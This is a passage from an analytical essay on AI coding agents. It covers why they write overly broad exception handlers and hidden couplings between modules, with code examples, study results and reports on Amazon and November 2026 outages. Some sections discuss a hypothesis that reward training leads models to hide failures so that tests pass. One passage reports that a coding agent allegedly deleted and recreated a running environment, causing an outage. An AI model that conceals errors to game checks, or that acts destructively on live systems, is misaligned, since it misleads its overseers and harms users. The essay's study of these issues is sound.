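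This is evidence against Parris, but it is weaker than it seems. The models wrote single functions from a one-paragraph description, and their functions were shorter and simpler than the human ones. A function with no error handling can't have an overly broad handler. The models were also old, with a ChatGPT version from April 2023. Agents in 2026 edit whole projects, run the tests and try again when something fails, and an agent has the most reason to add a broad handler in that last step. The study does show that people write many broad handlers in public code, which models learn from.

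### Rewards for code that runs

Parris's "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" proposes that training causes the excess. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on feedback about its answers, which in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from people's ratings. A program that returns a wrong or degraded result often gets a better rating than one that crashes, particularly if the rater only runs it once in a simple environment. Parris argues that over many rounds the model learns to make failures less visible rather than prevent them.

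The same could happen in training where a test determines the reward. Suppose an exercise used the invented issue about the nightly report, with a test that simulates a slow feed and checks that the report finishes. The agent's patch and the sound fix would both pass and earn the same reward. But a narrow handler that named the wrong exception type would fail, while `except Exception` would pass no matter which exception the feed client raised. This training would favour the broad handler unless another test checked that billing still holds the invoice.

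*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* reports an experiment, with no training involved, in which test feedback mostly improved behaviour that the developers had thought to test. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B was given its compiler and test errors and had up to four chances to repair its answer. With the paper's full context in the prompt, success on the developers' own tests rose from 86% to 96%. When the code also had to pass automatically generated tests, success rose only from 76% to 79%.

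Parris's data only partly fit the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts the excess in swallowed exceptions. But Parris chose all 15 checks because the hypothesis predicts those failures, and agents did no worse than people on three checks that also concern concealment (ambiguous return values, scattered fallbacks and unmarked degraded results). Parris accepts that the data don't support the strongest version, in which AI code would be worse on every check. Parris also cites a trial in which a language model accepted most of the code the scanner had flagged, but a model can overlook a defect for different reasons than it writes one.

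More importantly, comparing finished files can't separate the effect of training rewards from other causes. A direct test would give the same tasks to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to the version its developer later trained on feedback. If the rewards are responsible, the feedback-trained version should swallow more errors. The AIRA paper lists this comparison as future work. OpenAI's prompt against broad catches doesn't identify the cause either, because a developer would want that prompt whatever the cause.

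### Imitation of public code

A simpler explanation is that models write broad handlers because people do. Cotroneo and colleagues collected their human-written functions from the kind of public project that models train on. In earlier work that they cite, Improta and others got better code from a model by filtering low-quality functions out of its training data, though they judged quality with a general scanner and did not single out error handling.

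If agents only imitated the people they learned from, they would swallow errors about as often as those people do. If Parris's gap is real, something else must contribute to it. Training rewards could be one cause, but agents may also copy the most common form of a pattern into places where an experienced programmer would have left it out. Testing a base model would again help separate these explanations, because if copying is responsible, the model should already write too many broad handlers before any reward training.

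### Missing information about callers and errors

An agent may also write a poor handler because it lacks the facts it needs. In the example patch, the agent needed to know that billing holds an invoice when it receives `RateUnavailable`, and that fact is in another file. It also needed to know what the feed client raises when the feed is slow. A programmer often learns this from the first real failure and writes the handler afterwards. An agent that writes the handler in advance has to guess, and it can use `except Exception` to catch whatever the client raises.

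Under both explanations, models should write better handlers when they have better information. Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CATCHALL*. They gave models code that could fail, taken from Android apps, and asked for the `catch` block, Java's counterpart of `except`. For 100 cases from four apps, they put the generated block into the app and ran tests that triggered the exception. Given only the code in question, GPT-4o passed 13. It passed 25 with RepoCoder, a general method that retrieves related code from the same project, and 29 with CatchAll, the researchers' own method. DeepSeek-V3 passed 10, 23 and 26 respectively.

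CatchAll adds three kinds of information to the prompt: which exceptions the called library functions have raised in other projects, a trace of function calls across the project's files, and handling patterns from similar code. The researchers removed each in turn and ran GPT-4o again.

| Information given to GPT-4o | Cases passed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The code alone | 13 |
| All three kinds | 29 |
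| Without the call trace | 23 |
| Without the handling patterns | 21 |
| Without the list of likely exceptions | 9 |

The list of likely exceptions, which comes from other people's projects, mattered most. This fits the idea that models write poor handlers because they don't know which errors will occur. In a larger set of 1,000 cases, GPT-4o chose the same exception type as the original developer 39.2% of the time from the code alone and 53.6% with CatchAll. There is less evidence that seeing the callers helps. Without the call trace, the tool succeeded in six fewer cases, but the trace includes both the functions that the code calls and the functions that call it, so this result doesn't show how much the callers contributed.

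CatchAll also scores a model on whether it handles an exception as the app's developer did. Developers swallow errors too, so a high score doesn't guarantee sound error handling. One of the paper's prompts gives, as an example of a good pattern, a block that catches `RuntimeException`, logs it and fills in a default value, which is close to what the agent did in `get_rate`. Such a handler might pass the test because the app no longer crashes. The results show that context helps a model imitate a project's existing error handling, which improves the code only if that handling is sound.

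*Retrofitting Code* tests the opposite skill, raising exceptions. The researchers removed the checks from 304 Java methods and asked models to restore them from the developers' tests. Extra context from the project improved the results for all five models, including these two:

| Model and tests | Without extra context | With extra context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, developers' tests | 73.4% | 85.9% |
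| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, generated tests added | 63.6% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, developers' tests | 82.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, generated tests added | 65.5% | 77.3% |

For Qwen, the single piece of added context that helped most was a list of the methods and variables available to the code, followed by the correct way to construct each exception. Much of the improvement came from more of the code compiling. Telling the model which exceptions had occurred during the tests made no difference by itself, perhaps because the tests already named the expected exception. The added context did not include a list of callers.

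Some of the missing facts aren't in the project. Spiros Xanthos, who runs the software company Resolve AI, told IT Brew in *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* that most of the context a model needs is in the live system and the outside services it works with. For example, an agent could search the whole project and still not find out how the exchange rate feed behaves when it malfunctions, unless somebody had written that down or kept the logs.

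More than one of these explanations could be true. Missing information has the best support so far as a cause of wrong handlers, because the results changed when researchers changed the information. None of these studies varied the training reward in the same way. But neither context study counted swallowed errors, so an agent with enough information might still catch the right exception and hide it.

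### Amazon's outages

Press coverage has linked several large outages to AI coding tools, and Amazon's are the best documented. In March 2026 its retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which left shoppers unable to check out or see prices and account pages for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the problem. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting the document was written for.

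Amazon disputes the newspaper's account, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. According to Amazon, an engineer in that one case followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon has the most to lose, but its statement is specific, and the leaked phrase "GenAI-assisted changes" is broad enough to cover an engineer who asked an assistant for advice.

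The accounts also conflict over what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, again relying on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need senior sign-off. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews before each deployment. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be accurate if the two-review rule applies to every change, AI-assisted or not.

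In an earlier case, recounted by Tech Brew (2026), the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage at AWS in December by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon blames human error. Even if the report is right, Kiro did the damage by acting directly on a running system, which is a different risk from a patch that passes review and hides a fault.

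No one has publicly traced any of these outages to a swallowed error in AI-written code. The faulty changes are not public, so outsiders can't check Amazon's denial or the claims Amazon was responding to.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency within days of each other. The L.A. Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that companies and officials blamed many of the failures on misconfigurations, faulty updates and technical errors, and denied that AI agents had caused them. Some experts interviewed for the article doubted that so many failures could be unrelated.

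Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to install fixes, and that the fixes break things. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for his team linked badly installed patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. In this account AI found the flaws, but the article does not establish who or what wrote the patches. It also leaves open how far the fault lay with the AI's recommendations or with the people who approved them.

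The agencies' statements are even more cautious. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* reports that the NSA described a temporary loss of service during routine maintenance and did not mention AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced its failure to excess data on its telecommunications network, with two possible sources, including a site where a contractor had been installing a new router. Warner himself said there was no evidence that AI had contributed to the FAA outage, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026).

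This bears on what happens when patches arrive faster than people can check them, but it isn't evidence about AI-written error handling. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that whoever approves a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". More testing time might not solve that problem.

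## Ways a patch creates hidden couplings

A person who approves an update often sees a recommendation but not the systems the update affects. Likewise, a person who approves a ten-line patch often doesn't see which other parts of the program it affects. The example patch at least contains an import line that a reviewer can follow to billing's table, but many couplings have no such line. A tool can read every import in a program and draw an import graph, with a point for each module and an arrow for each import. Couplings that appear in this graph are fairly easy to find. To find the others, a person or tool has to work out what the code does.

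### What one module assumes about another

In 1971 David Parnas proposed that the connections between modules are the assumptions they make about each other, not just the calls and data that pass between them. *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a blog summary of his paper, includes a reader's account of how such assumptions form unnoticed. HBase, a database, writes its files through a storage system called HDFS. It came to rely on several threads (parallel strands of one program) being able to write safely to the same HDFS output stream, which the Java specification doesn't require. HBase broke when HDFS gained an encrypted stream without the same protection, and the HDFS developers learned of the assumption only then.

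Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, recommended limiting such assumptions through information hiding, in which each module keeps a design decision to itself. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. In one, every module reads the stored text directly, so a change in how the program packs characters into memory affects every module. In the other, a single module stores the text and the rest obtain characters through its functions, so the same change affects only that module. Parnas noted that both designs could produce an identical running program. A test that only runs the program therefore could not show which design is harder to change.

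Meilir Page-Jones later gave programmers more precise terms for coupling. Rivero (2018) explains in *Connascence* that two pieces of code are connascent if some change to one would require changing the other, or at least checking it carefully, to keep the program correct. Page-Jones distinguished static forms of connascence, which are visible in the code, from dynamic forms, which depend on how the program runs. The exchange rate program could contain all nine forms.

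| Form | What has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name (static) | What something is called | Billing calls `get_rate` by that name |
| Type (static) | The kind of value | Billing multiplies the rate, so it has to be a number |
| Meaning (static) | What a value stands for | After the patch, 1.0 can be a real rate or a missing one |
| Position (static) | The order of values | `send` expects the invoice first and the amount second |
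| Algorithm (static) | The method of calculation | The report and billing round dollar amounts the same way |
| Execution (dynamic) | The order of events | Billing has to finish before its table contains any rates |
| Timing (dynamic) | How long something takes | The feed has to answer within five seconds |
| Value (dynamic) | Values that limit each other | An invoice total has to equal the sum of its lines |
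| Identity (dynamic) | Which object is in use | `rates` and billing have to use the same table, not copies |

Dynamic forms are harder to detect. Rivero advises using weaker, more explicit forms as the distance between two pieces of code grows. A dependence on execution order may therefore be harmless within one function but risky between modules. The example patch adds an execution-order dependence between `rates` and billing.

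### Couplings that the import graph shows

Many programs arrange their modules in layers, each of which imports only from the one below. Suppose that web pages use billing and billing uses the database. An issue complains that the account page is slow, and a patch skips the middle layer:

```diff
 # web/account_page.py
-from billing import balances
+from storage import db

 def amount_owed(customer):
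-    return balances.owed(customer)
+    return db.sum("unpaid_invoices", customer=customer)
```

The page is faster and the amount is correct. A year later the company introduces credit notes, and a developer changes `balances.owed` to subtract them. Billing's tests pass, but the account page overstates what customers with credit notes owe. The import graph shows that the page bypasses billing, while a reviewer sees only an ordinary import. A faster query inside `balances.owed` would have fixed the page without bypassing billing.

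A patch can also create a cycle and avoid the start-up error that often exposes one. In this example, `billing.invoices` already imports `customers` to look up addresses:

```diff
 # customers.py
 def close_account(customer):
+    from billing import invoices
+    invoices.send_final(customer)
     db.mark_closed(customer)
```

If the import were at the top of the file, the program might fail to start, because each file would need the other to finish loading first. Inside the function, the import runs only when someone closes an account, after both files have loaded. If a developer later reuses `customers.py` in a support tool that doesn't include billing, the tool will start normally and fail the first time someone closes an account. Programmers also put imports inside functions for good reasons, such as to postpone loading a slow library, so an import's position doesn't prove there is a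 cycle.

Whether the example patch creates a cycle depends on how a tool groups files in the dependency graph. `billing/invoices.py` imports `rates.py`, which now imports `billing/cache.py`. If `cache.py` imports neither of the others, a graph of individual files has no cycle, but a graph that treats `billing` as one unit has a cycle between `billing` and `rates.py`.

Sometimes the graph doesn't change at all because the arrow is already there. Suppose an issue asks for refunds to be left out of a total in the nightly report, and the ledger module has no function for that:

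```diff
 # report/nightly.py
-total = ledger.total()
+total = sum(amount for amount in ledger._entries if amount > 0)
```

Python doesn't stop other modules from using a name that starts with an underscore, but by convention such a name is internal to its module, so the ledger's developer may assume that no other file uses `_entries`. If that developer starts storing amounts in cents and adjusts `total()` to match, the report, which reads `_entries` directly, will show a total a hundred times too large.

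### Couplings without an import

Two modules can share data that either of them may change. An agent asked to tidy up might remove a copy that looks unnecessary:

```diff
 # currencies.py
 def active():
-    return list(_active)
+    return _active
```

Every caller now receives the module's own list. Months later, a developer writes code for the report that removes dollars from this list, because the report covers only foreign currencies. The report is correct and its code never refers to billing, but billing runs next, finds no dollars in the list and rejects every dollar invoice until the program restarts.

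*Client--Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) describes a similar simplification by a human maintainer of a Java library. The method `getTokenList` used to copy an internal array into a new list, and the maintainer replaced the copying with a call to Java's built-in `Arrays.asList`. The caller still gets a list, but inserting or removing an item now raises an exception, and reordering the list may have side effects.

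Modules can also share a name in some outside store, such as a cache key, an environment variable or a database column:

```diff
 # report/nightly.py
+if cache.get("billing:last_run") == today():
+    add_section(invoice_summary())
```

If billing later stores a date and time under this key instead of a date, the comparison is never true and the report leaves out the section without raising an error. Searching the project for the key would find both the code that writes it and the code that reads it, unless one of them builds the key from parts, as in `f"{job}:last_run"`.

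thoughtbot's *Connascence as a vocabulary to discuss Coupling* describes a version of this problem that is common in programs built with Rails, a framework for web applications. The program saves an order's status in the database as its position in a list. Translated into Python, a later patch adds a status:

```diff
-STATUSES = ["pending", "published", "delivered"]
+STATUSES = ["pending", "held", "published", "delivered"]
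```

The database stores a 1 for each published order, but the new code reads 1 as "held". The code misreads only old records, so a test that starts with an empty database passes. Writing the number beside each status name in the code fixes this.

A copied rule creates a coupling between the two copies. This patch saves a database query by repeating billing's rule that an invoice number has six digits:

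```diff
 # web/search.py
 def find_invoice(text):
+    if not re.fullmatch(r"INV-\d{6}", text):
+        return None
     return db.find_one("invoices", number=text)
```

When the company reaches its millionth invoice and billing switches to seven digits, the search page will incorrectly report that the newest invoices don't exist. Parnas's slides, *Modularization by Information Hiding*, call this kind of problem the "Napkin of Doom". Compiler and database experts agree on a data format over lunch and write it on a napkin, which is then filed. The format later changes, but nobody updates the napkin, and the two components no longer work together.

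Copying is sometimes correct. If two limits happen to be 500 characters for unrelated reasons, a shared constant would tie together rules that ought to change separately. The test, from Page-Jones's definition, is whether changing one would require changing the other.

A job can also rely on another job having run first. Suppose billing writes a file of totals at 1 a.m., and a patch to the statistics job, which runs at 2 a.m., reads it:

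```diff
 # stats/daily.py
+totals = read_csv("/data/billing_totals.csv")
```

If an administrator moves billing to 3 a.m. to spread the load, the statistics job will publish the previous day's totals under the new date, even though neither program's code has changed. Parnas saw the same risk in his first indexing design, whose output module expected another module to have finished the index, and he advised keeping the order of processing inside one module where practical. The order is easier to see within a single module. In a loop from Chariot Solutions' *Connascence Examined* (2012) that submits each receipt, files a copy and then purges the receipt, a programmer can tell at a glance that the purge has to come last.

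A project's history can reveal some of these couplings. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), which examines a large library of computer-checked mathematics, treats two modules as likely to share a hidden dependency if pull requests often change both and neither imports the other. This method can't detect a coupling that a patch has just created, because the two modules don't yet have a history of changing together.

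### Callers that depend on how a function fails

Callers also make assumptions about how a function fails. A patch that changes the error contract therefore affects other modules even if the diff touches only one file, and it can do damage without swallowing anything:

```diff
 # storage.py
 def upload(path):
-    server.put(path)
+    try:
+        server.put(path)
+    except ConnectionError as exc:
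+        raise StorageError(path) from exc
```

The handler is narrow and keeps the original cause. But suppose that a backup job calls `upload`, and that a scheduler runs the job:

```python
# scheduler.py
try:
    job.run()
except ConnectionError:
    retry_later(job)
```

Before the patch, a short network fault led to a retry. Now the scheduler has no handler for `StorageError`, so the fault stops the scheduler and every job still waiting to run. `scheduler.py` does not mention `upload` or `storage`, so a reviewer who searches for either name won't find the file.

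Robillard and Murphy (2000), in *Designing Robust Java Programs with Exceptions*, call exception handling a global design problem because changing the exceptions a method can raise may affect handlers many calls away. The compiler will usually find the calls that need updating when a programmer adds a parameter to a Java method, but affected handlers can be harder to find. Searching for the exception's name can miss a handler that catches it through a broader type, and can return unrelated handlers because other methods may raise the same exception.

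Robillard and Murphy had this problem with their own analysis tool, which had 136 classes in five components. They specified in advance the few exceptions that could leave each component, but still lost control of the exception structure before they finished the tool.

A caller may depend on `None` instead of an exception. Suppose a sales module asks a colleague to set a discount whenever this function returns `None`:

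```diff
 def discount_for(customer):
-    return DISCOUNTS.get(customer.id)
+    return DISCOUNTS.get(customer.id, 0)
```

After the patch, customers without an entry get no discount, and the sales team never hears about them. The opposite change can also break callers. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a library method that used to return null for a missing key and now throws an exception.

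Such changes are common in ordinary library updates. In one study covered by the review, researchers examined 296 cases in which a Java library method kept its signature but behaved differently. In 105 of them (35.5%), the method began to throw an exception, stopped throwing one or threw a different type. According to the review, these changes cause no compiler error and surface only when a caller relies on the old behaviour. The count covers library updates, not agents' patches, and doesn't separate methods that stopped reporting failures from those that started, so it supports the general point but provides little evidence about swallowed errors.

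### How the two defects meet in the example patch

The example patch disables billing's handler without editing billing's files, and Python gives no warning. When the feed fails, the list of held invoices stays empty, so staff who check it could easily assume that nothing is wrong.

Java offers partial protection. A Java method must declare any checked exception that it lets pass to callers. According to *What Java Developers Know About Compatibility, And Why This Matters* (2014), removing a declared exception can make the compiler report that a caller's `catch` block is unreachable. If the program were written in Java and `RateUnavailable` were a checked exception, removing its declaration would make the compiler reject billing's code. But Java lets a method declare an exception that it never throws, so billing would still compile if the agent swallowed the exception and left the declaration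 in place.

Many Java exceptions are unchecked and need no declaration. Robillard and Murphy made two of their own exceptions unchecked to avoid declaring them in roughly two to ten methods in each of 100 classes.

The patch's other defect is inside the broad handler, where `get_rate` reads billing's table. It does this only after a failed request, so on a normal night the order of jobs doesn't affect the rates. Suppose an administrator later schedules a restart of the program every evening to free memory. The report and the invoices both request rates before billing fills the table, so the table is now empty whenever `get_rate` reads it, and every failed request produces a rate of 1.0. The administrator has changed neither module and would have no reason to connect a restart with exchange rates.

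A change to the table could be even more expensive. A developer might store about 149 in `LAST_RATES` instead of 0.0067 so that invoices show yen per dollar. They would update billing's own uses of the table in the same patch, and those would work. The next time the feed failed, `get_rate` would return 149, and the customer with the 100,000 yen invoice would be billed about 14.9 million dollars.

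The sound fix changes the contract too, and Robillard and Murphy describe a cost of such changes. In their tool, one exception came to mean either that a component could not start because of a file problem or that a later lookup had failed. They then found it difficult to write a handler that told users their environment was set up wrongly. The sound fix similarly uses `RateUnavailable` for both a missing rate and a slow feed, so a future caller could not easily retry only after a timeout. A more specific exception would allow that:

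```python
class FeedTimeout(RateUnavailable):
    """The feed did not answer in time."""
```

A Python handler also catches the subtypes of the exception it names. If the sound fix raised `FeedTimeout`, the report and billing would handle it unchanged, and a new caller could still distinguish it. Making `StorageError` a subtype of `ConnectionError` would repair the scheduler example in the same way.

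### Why working file by file favours these shortcuts

A source file lists the code it uses but not the code that uses it, so the original `rates.py` doesn't mention billing. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to map the dependencies between functions. The tool has the model identify only the functions that a given function calls, because models find these far more easily than its callers. In a manual check, the model found all of them for 93.22% of functions, partly because they were in the same file or in its import lines. An agent can search a project for callers, but a name search won't find a scheduler several calls away or a shared cache key.

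Models also have trouble picking out coupling among unrelated code. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 models could recognise tight coupling deliberately built into Java classes. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed couplings and false ones. The largest model scored about 0.9 on the simplest task. Without hints, it scored 0.59 at finding the coupled classes, and this fell to 0.27 as the researchers added unrelated classes. Current agents may do better, since these models are older and saw only outlines of the classes, but a real project contains far more unrelated code than the test did.

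An agent may also break a design rule that it has just read. Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, asked three models to write a small book-lending service, five times each. The prompt required business logic with no database code or outside libraries. It also demanded a cache for speed, which Slater included to tempt the models into breaking the rule. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, did so in four of its five runs. In one, the file that defines a book began like this:

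```python
# domain/book.py
from infrastructure.sqlite_repo import SqliteRepo
import urllib3
```

The first import brings the database code directly into the business logic, and the second brings in a networking library. If a developer later replaced the database, the definition of a book would stop working too. Slater calls this "hallucinated coupling". The name is slightly misleading because the prompt had asked for the database module, though it hadn't given the business logic permission to import it.

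GPT-5.1 followed the rule in all five runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet broke it once by importing `time`, a module built into Python, which Slater rates as a minor violation. Slater suggests that models learn the shortcut from public code, where direct database calls are more common than careful separation, but the experiment didn't test this. The study gives a clear example of the shortcut, but it used only one prompt and five runs per model, and the models differed greatly in size, so it can't show how often current agents take the shortcut.

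The instructions for AI assistants in the project for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbid changing another component through its storage keys and require a proper interface instead. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) imagines an agent that has to save a user's preferences between sessions. It finds that another component already stores related settings, and reads and writes them directly. The import graph doesn't show this dependency, but if that component's developers later rename a key such as `terminal.integrated.fontSize`, the agent's feature will lose the setting. Sharma based the scenario on the instructions and on conversations with an agent, not on a patch that an agent submitted. Sharma suggests that agents may overlook the instruction, or may prioritize nearby code patterns and the immediate task over it.

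Parnas would have expected a capable programmer to take this shortcut. The blog summary of his 1971 paper quotes his view that a good programmer uses whatever information is available, including the internals of other modules. He proposed withholding that information, and in a 2016 comment on the summary he confirmed that he still considered it harmful to give a module's source code to people outside its team. An agent can usually access the whole project, so it can find `LAST_RATES` as easily as any public function.

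This seems to conflict with the evidence that agents write better handlers when they have more context. But Parnas wanted programmers to receive documentation of each module's interface in place of its code, and the two kinds of information have different effects. Knowing how billing stores its rates made the bad patch possible, while knowing what `get_rate` promised on failure would have argued against it. A short description in `rates.py` could have supplied that promise:

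```python
def get_rate(currency):
    """Return the current value of one unit in dollars.

    Raise RateUnavailable if the feed has no rate.
    Never return an old or default rate.
    """
```

An agent editing the function could read this text without having to find billing. Its edit might still contradict the description, as Llama 3's output broke the rule in Slater's prompt, but a reviewer could then see the contradiction within the same file.

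## What repositories and benchmarks show about coupling

Hidden couplings are hard to count because they aren't visible in the code. Researchers have instead counted dependencies that a tool can read from the code, or measured complexity and test results, which are related to coupling but can change when coupling doesn't.

### Instability and architectural smells

A module's incoming dependencies, written Ca, are the other modules that depend on it. Its outgoing dependencies, Ce, are the modules it depends on. The two counts give the module's instability, I:

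I = Ce / (Ca + Ce)

A module with an instability (I) of 0 depends on no other modules, but others depend on it, so a change to it can affect them but their changes can't affect it. The reverse is true of a module with an I of 1. High instability isn't necessarily a flaw. The script that starts a program normally has an I of 1, because it imports other modules and nothing imports it.

Suppose three modules import `rates`, and `rates` imports only the feed client. Its Ca is 3 and its Ce is 1, so I is 1/4, or 0.25. The example patch adds an import from billing, which raises Ce to 2 (not counting `logging`, which comes with Python) and I to 2/5, or 0.40. A harmless import would have raised I by the same amount.

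Architectural smells are recurring harmful patterns in a program's dependency graph. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked for four of them with Arcan, a Java analysis tool.

| Smell | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Packages depend on each other in a circle |
| Unstable dependency | A package depends on a less stable one, with a higher I |
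| Hub-like dependency | A component has many incoming and many outgoing dependencies |
| God component | An oversized package has too many responsibilities |

The example patch creates a cycle only if a tool treats billing as one unit. The same would be true of an unstable dependency in a Java version of the patch. Suppose billing is one package that imports three others, and nothing imports it. Its instability (I) is 1 before the patch and falls to 0.75 afterwards, because `rates` now depends on it. Since `rates` has an I of 0.40, it now depends on a less stable package. This smell doesn't appear between individual files, because `billing/cache.py` imports nothing and so has an I of 0.

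### Smells in 151 Java projects

Larsen and Moghaddam examined 74 open-source Java projects that had started using an agent and 77 similar projects with no sign of one. They identified agent use from files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which holds instructions for Anthropic's agent, and from commit messages that credit an AI tool as co-author. They analysed monthly snapshots of each project over 13 months, from six months before adoption to six months after, 1,811 snapshots in total.

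The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others over the same months. This removes trends that affect both groups. The method assumes that the groups would have developed alike without agents, and their similar trends before adoption support that assumption.

After adoption, code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison projects (p = 0.003), but the number of smells rose by only 1.1% (p = 0.82). Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, fell by 6.7% (p = 0.004). Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if adoption had no effect.

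That fall isn't an improvement. A project with 300 smells in 60,000 lines has a density of 5. If the code grows by 12.8% and the smells stay as they are, the density falls to 4.4, although every cycle is still there. Larsen and Moghaddam make the same point and warn against headlines claiming that AI improves architecture. (Dividing the two changes gives a fall of about 10%. The published figure is smaller mainly because the researchers added one to each density before taking logarithms, which dampens changes in small numbers.)

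Only unstable dependencies showed any sign of an increase. Their number rose by 5.8% (p = 0.032), which would be significant if the researchers had tested only one smell. They tested four, which made a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the lowest of the four p-values by four, which gives 0.128, above the usual limit of 0.05. A real increase would fit the shortcut in the example patch, where a widely used module starts to depend on one that changes more often, but establishing one would take another study.

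The finding of no change in total smells is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells could have grown almost as fast as the code. The total mostly counts cycles, since the average snapshot had 333 of them and fewer than ten of each other type of smell. The results omit some of the largest projects because Arcan ran out of memory. A project's total can also stay level if developers remove as many smells as agents add. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest comparing dependency graphs directly to find the dependencies that AI tools introduced.

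Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, came closer to that by examining individual commits. They collected 184 dependency rules that developers had written in instruction files for agents, such as a ban on importing from one folder into another, and checked later commits against them. Commits with traces of an agent broke a rule 0.29% of the time, and other commits 0.16%. But only 14 violations occurred in 7,480 commits, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Agents may also have had bad examples to follow, since existing code already broke 33 of the 184 rules when developers wrote them.

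### Complexity inside functions

The results look worse for agents when researchers measure the code inside modules. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of comparison for 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 similar projects. After adoption, static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The projects also added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months.

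Larsen and Moghaddam report that the code in the Cursor study grew by 28.6%, so the 30% rise in warnings implies only about 1% more warnings per line. They take the rise in warnings as a sign that quality per line declined, but the rise in complexity is stronger evidence, because it clearly exceeded the growth in code and He et al. still found it after adjusting for the pace of development.

Neither measure counts dependencies between modules. Larsen and Moghaddam cite work by Esposito and others in which about a third of static analysis warnings never occurred together with an architectural smell.

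*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as they repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later steps add support for more languages and searches by code structure. At each step, the agent has to build on its existing code without remembering the earlier conversation or seeing the tests.

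The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, which shows how much of a program's complexity is in its most complicated functions. They first gave each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each `if` or loop. A function's mass is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its line count. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a mass of 160. Four small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, have a combined mass of 80. A program with these five functions has an erosion of 160/240, or 0.67.

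The agents' code averaged 0.68, against 0.34 for 473 human-run Python projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects' histories. It reportedly rose about five times as fast for agents, but that ratio compares benchmark steps, each of which adds a feature, with the gaps between randomly chosen commits.

Erosion can fall while coupling rises. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. Putting new logic in the main function raises erosion without adding a dependency to the import graph. Splitting the function into several modules would lower erosion but add dependencies, some of them useful. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that agents let functions grow too complicated, but little evidence about whether they connect modules badly.

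### Structural requirements and stronger models

Ghimire and Damian cite two further studies as evidence of structural problems in agents' code. They report that in one, *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 points as the task gained structural requirements. The May 2026 version of that paper gives the fall as 30 points for the more capable combinations of model and agent software.

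Dente and colleagues asked agents to build the same web service from scratch under different rules. Every task named a web framework (a library for building such services). Some also required a particular database, four layers with imports in one direction only, or an ORM (a library that translates between a program's objects and database records). The table shows the share of checks on the service's behaviour that passed, with each figure based on 12 runs. OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent are programs that let a model edit files and run commands.

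| Model and agent software | Framework only | Layers added | Database also added | ORM also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

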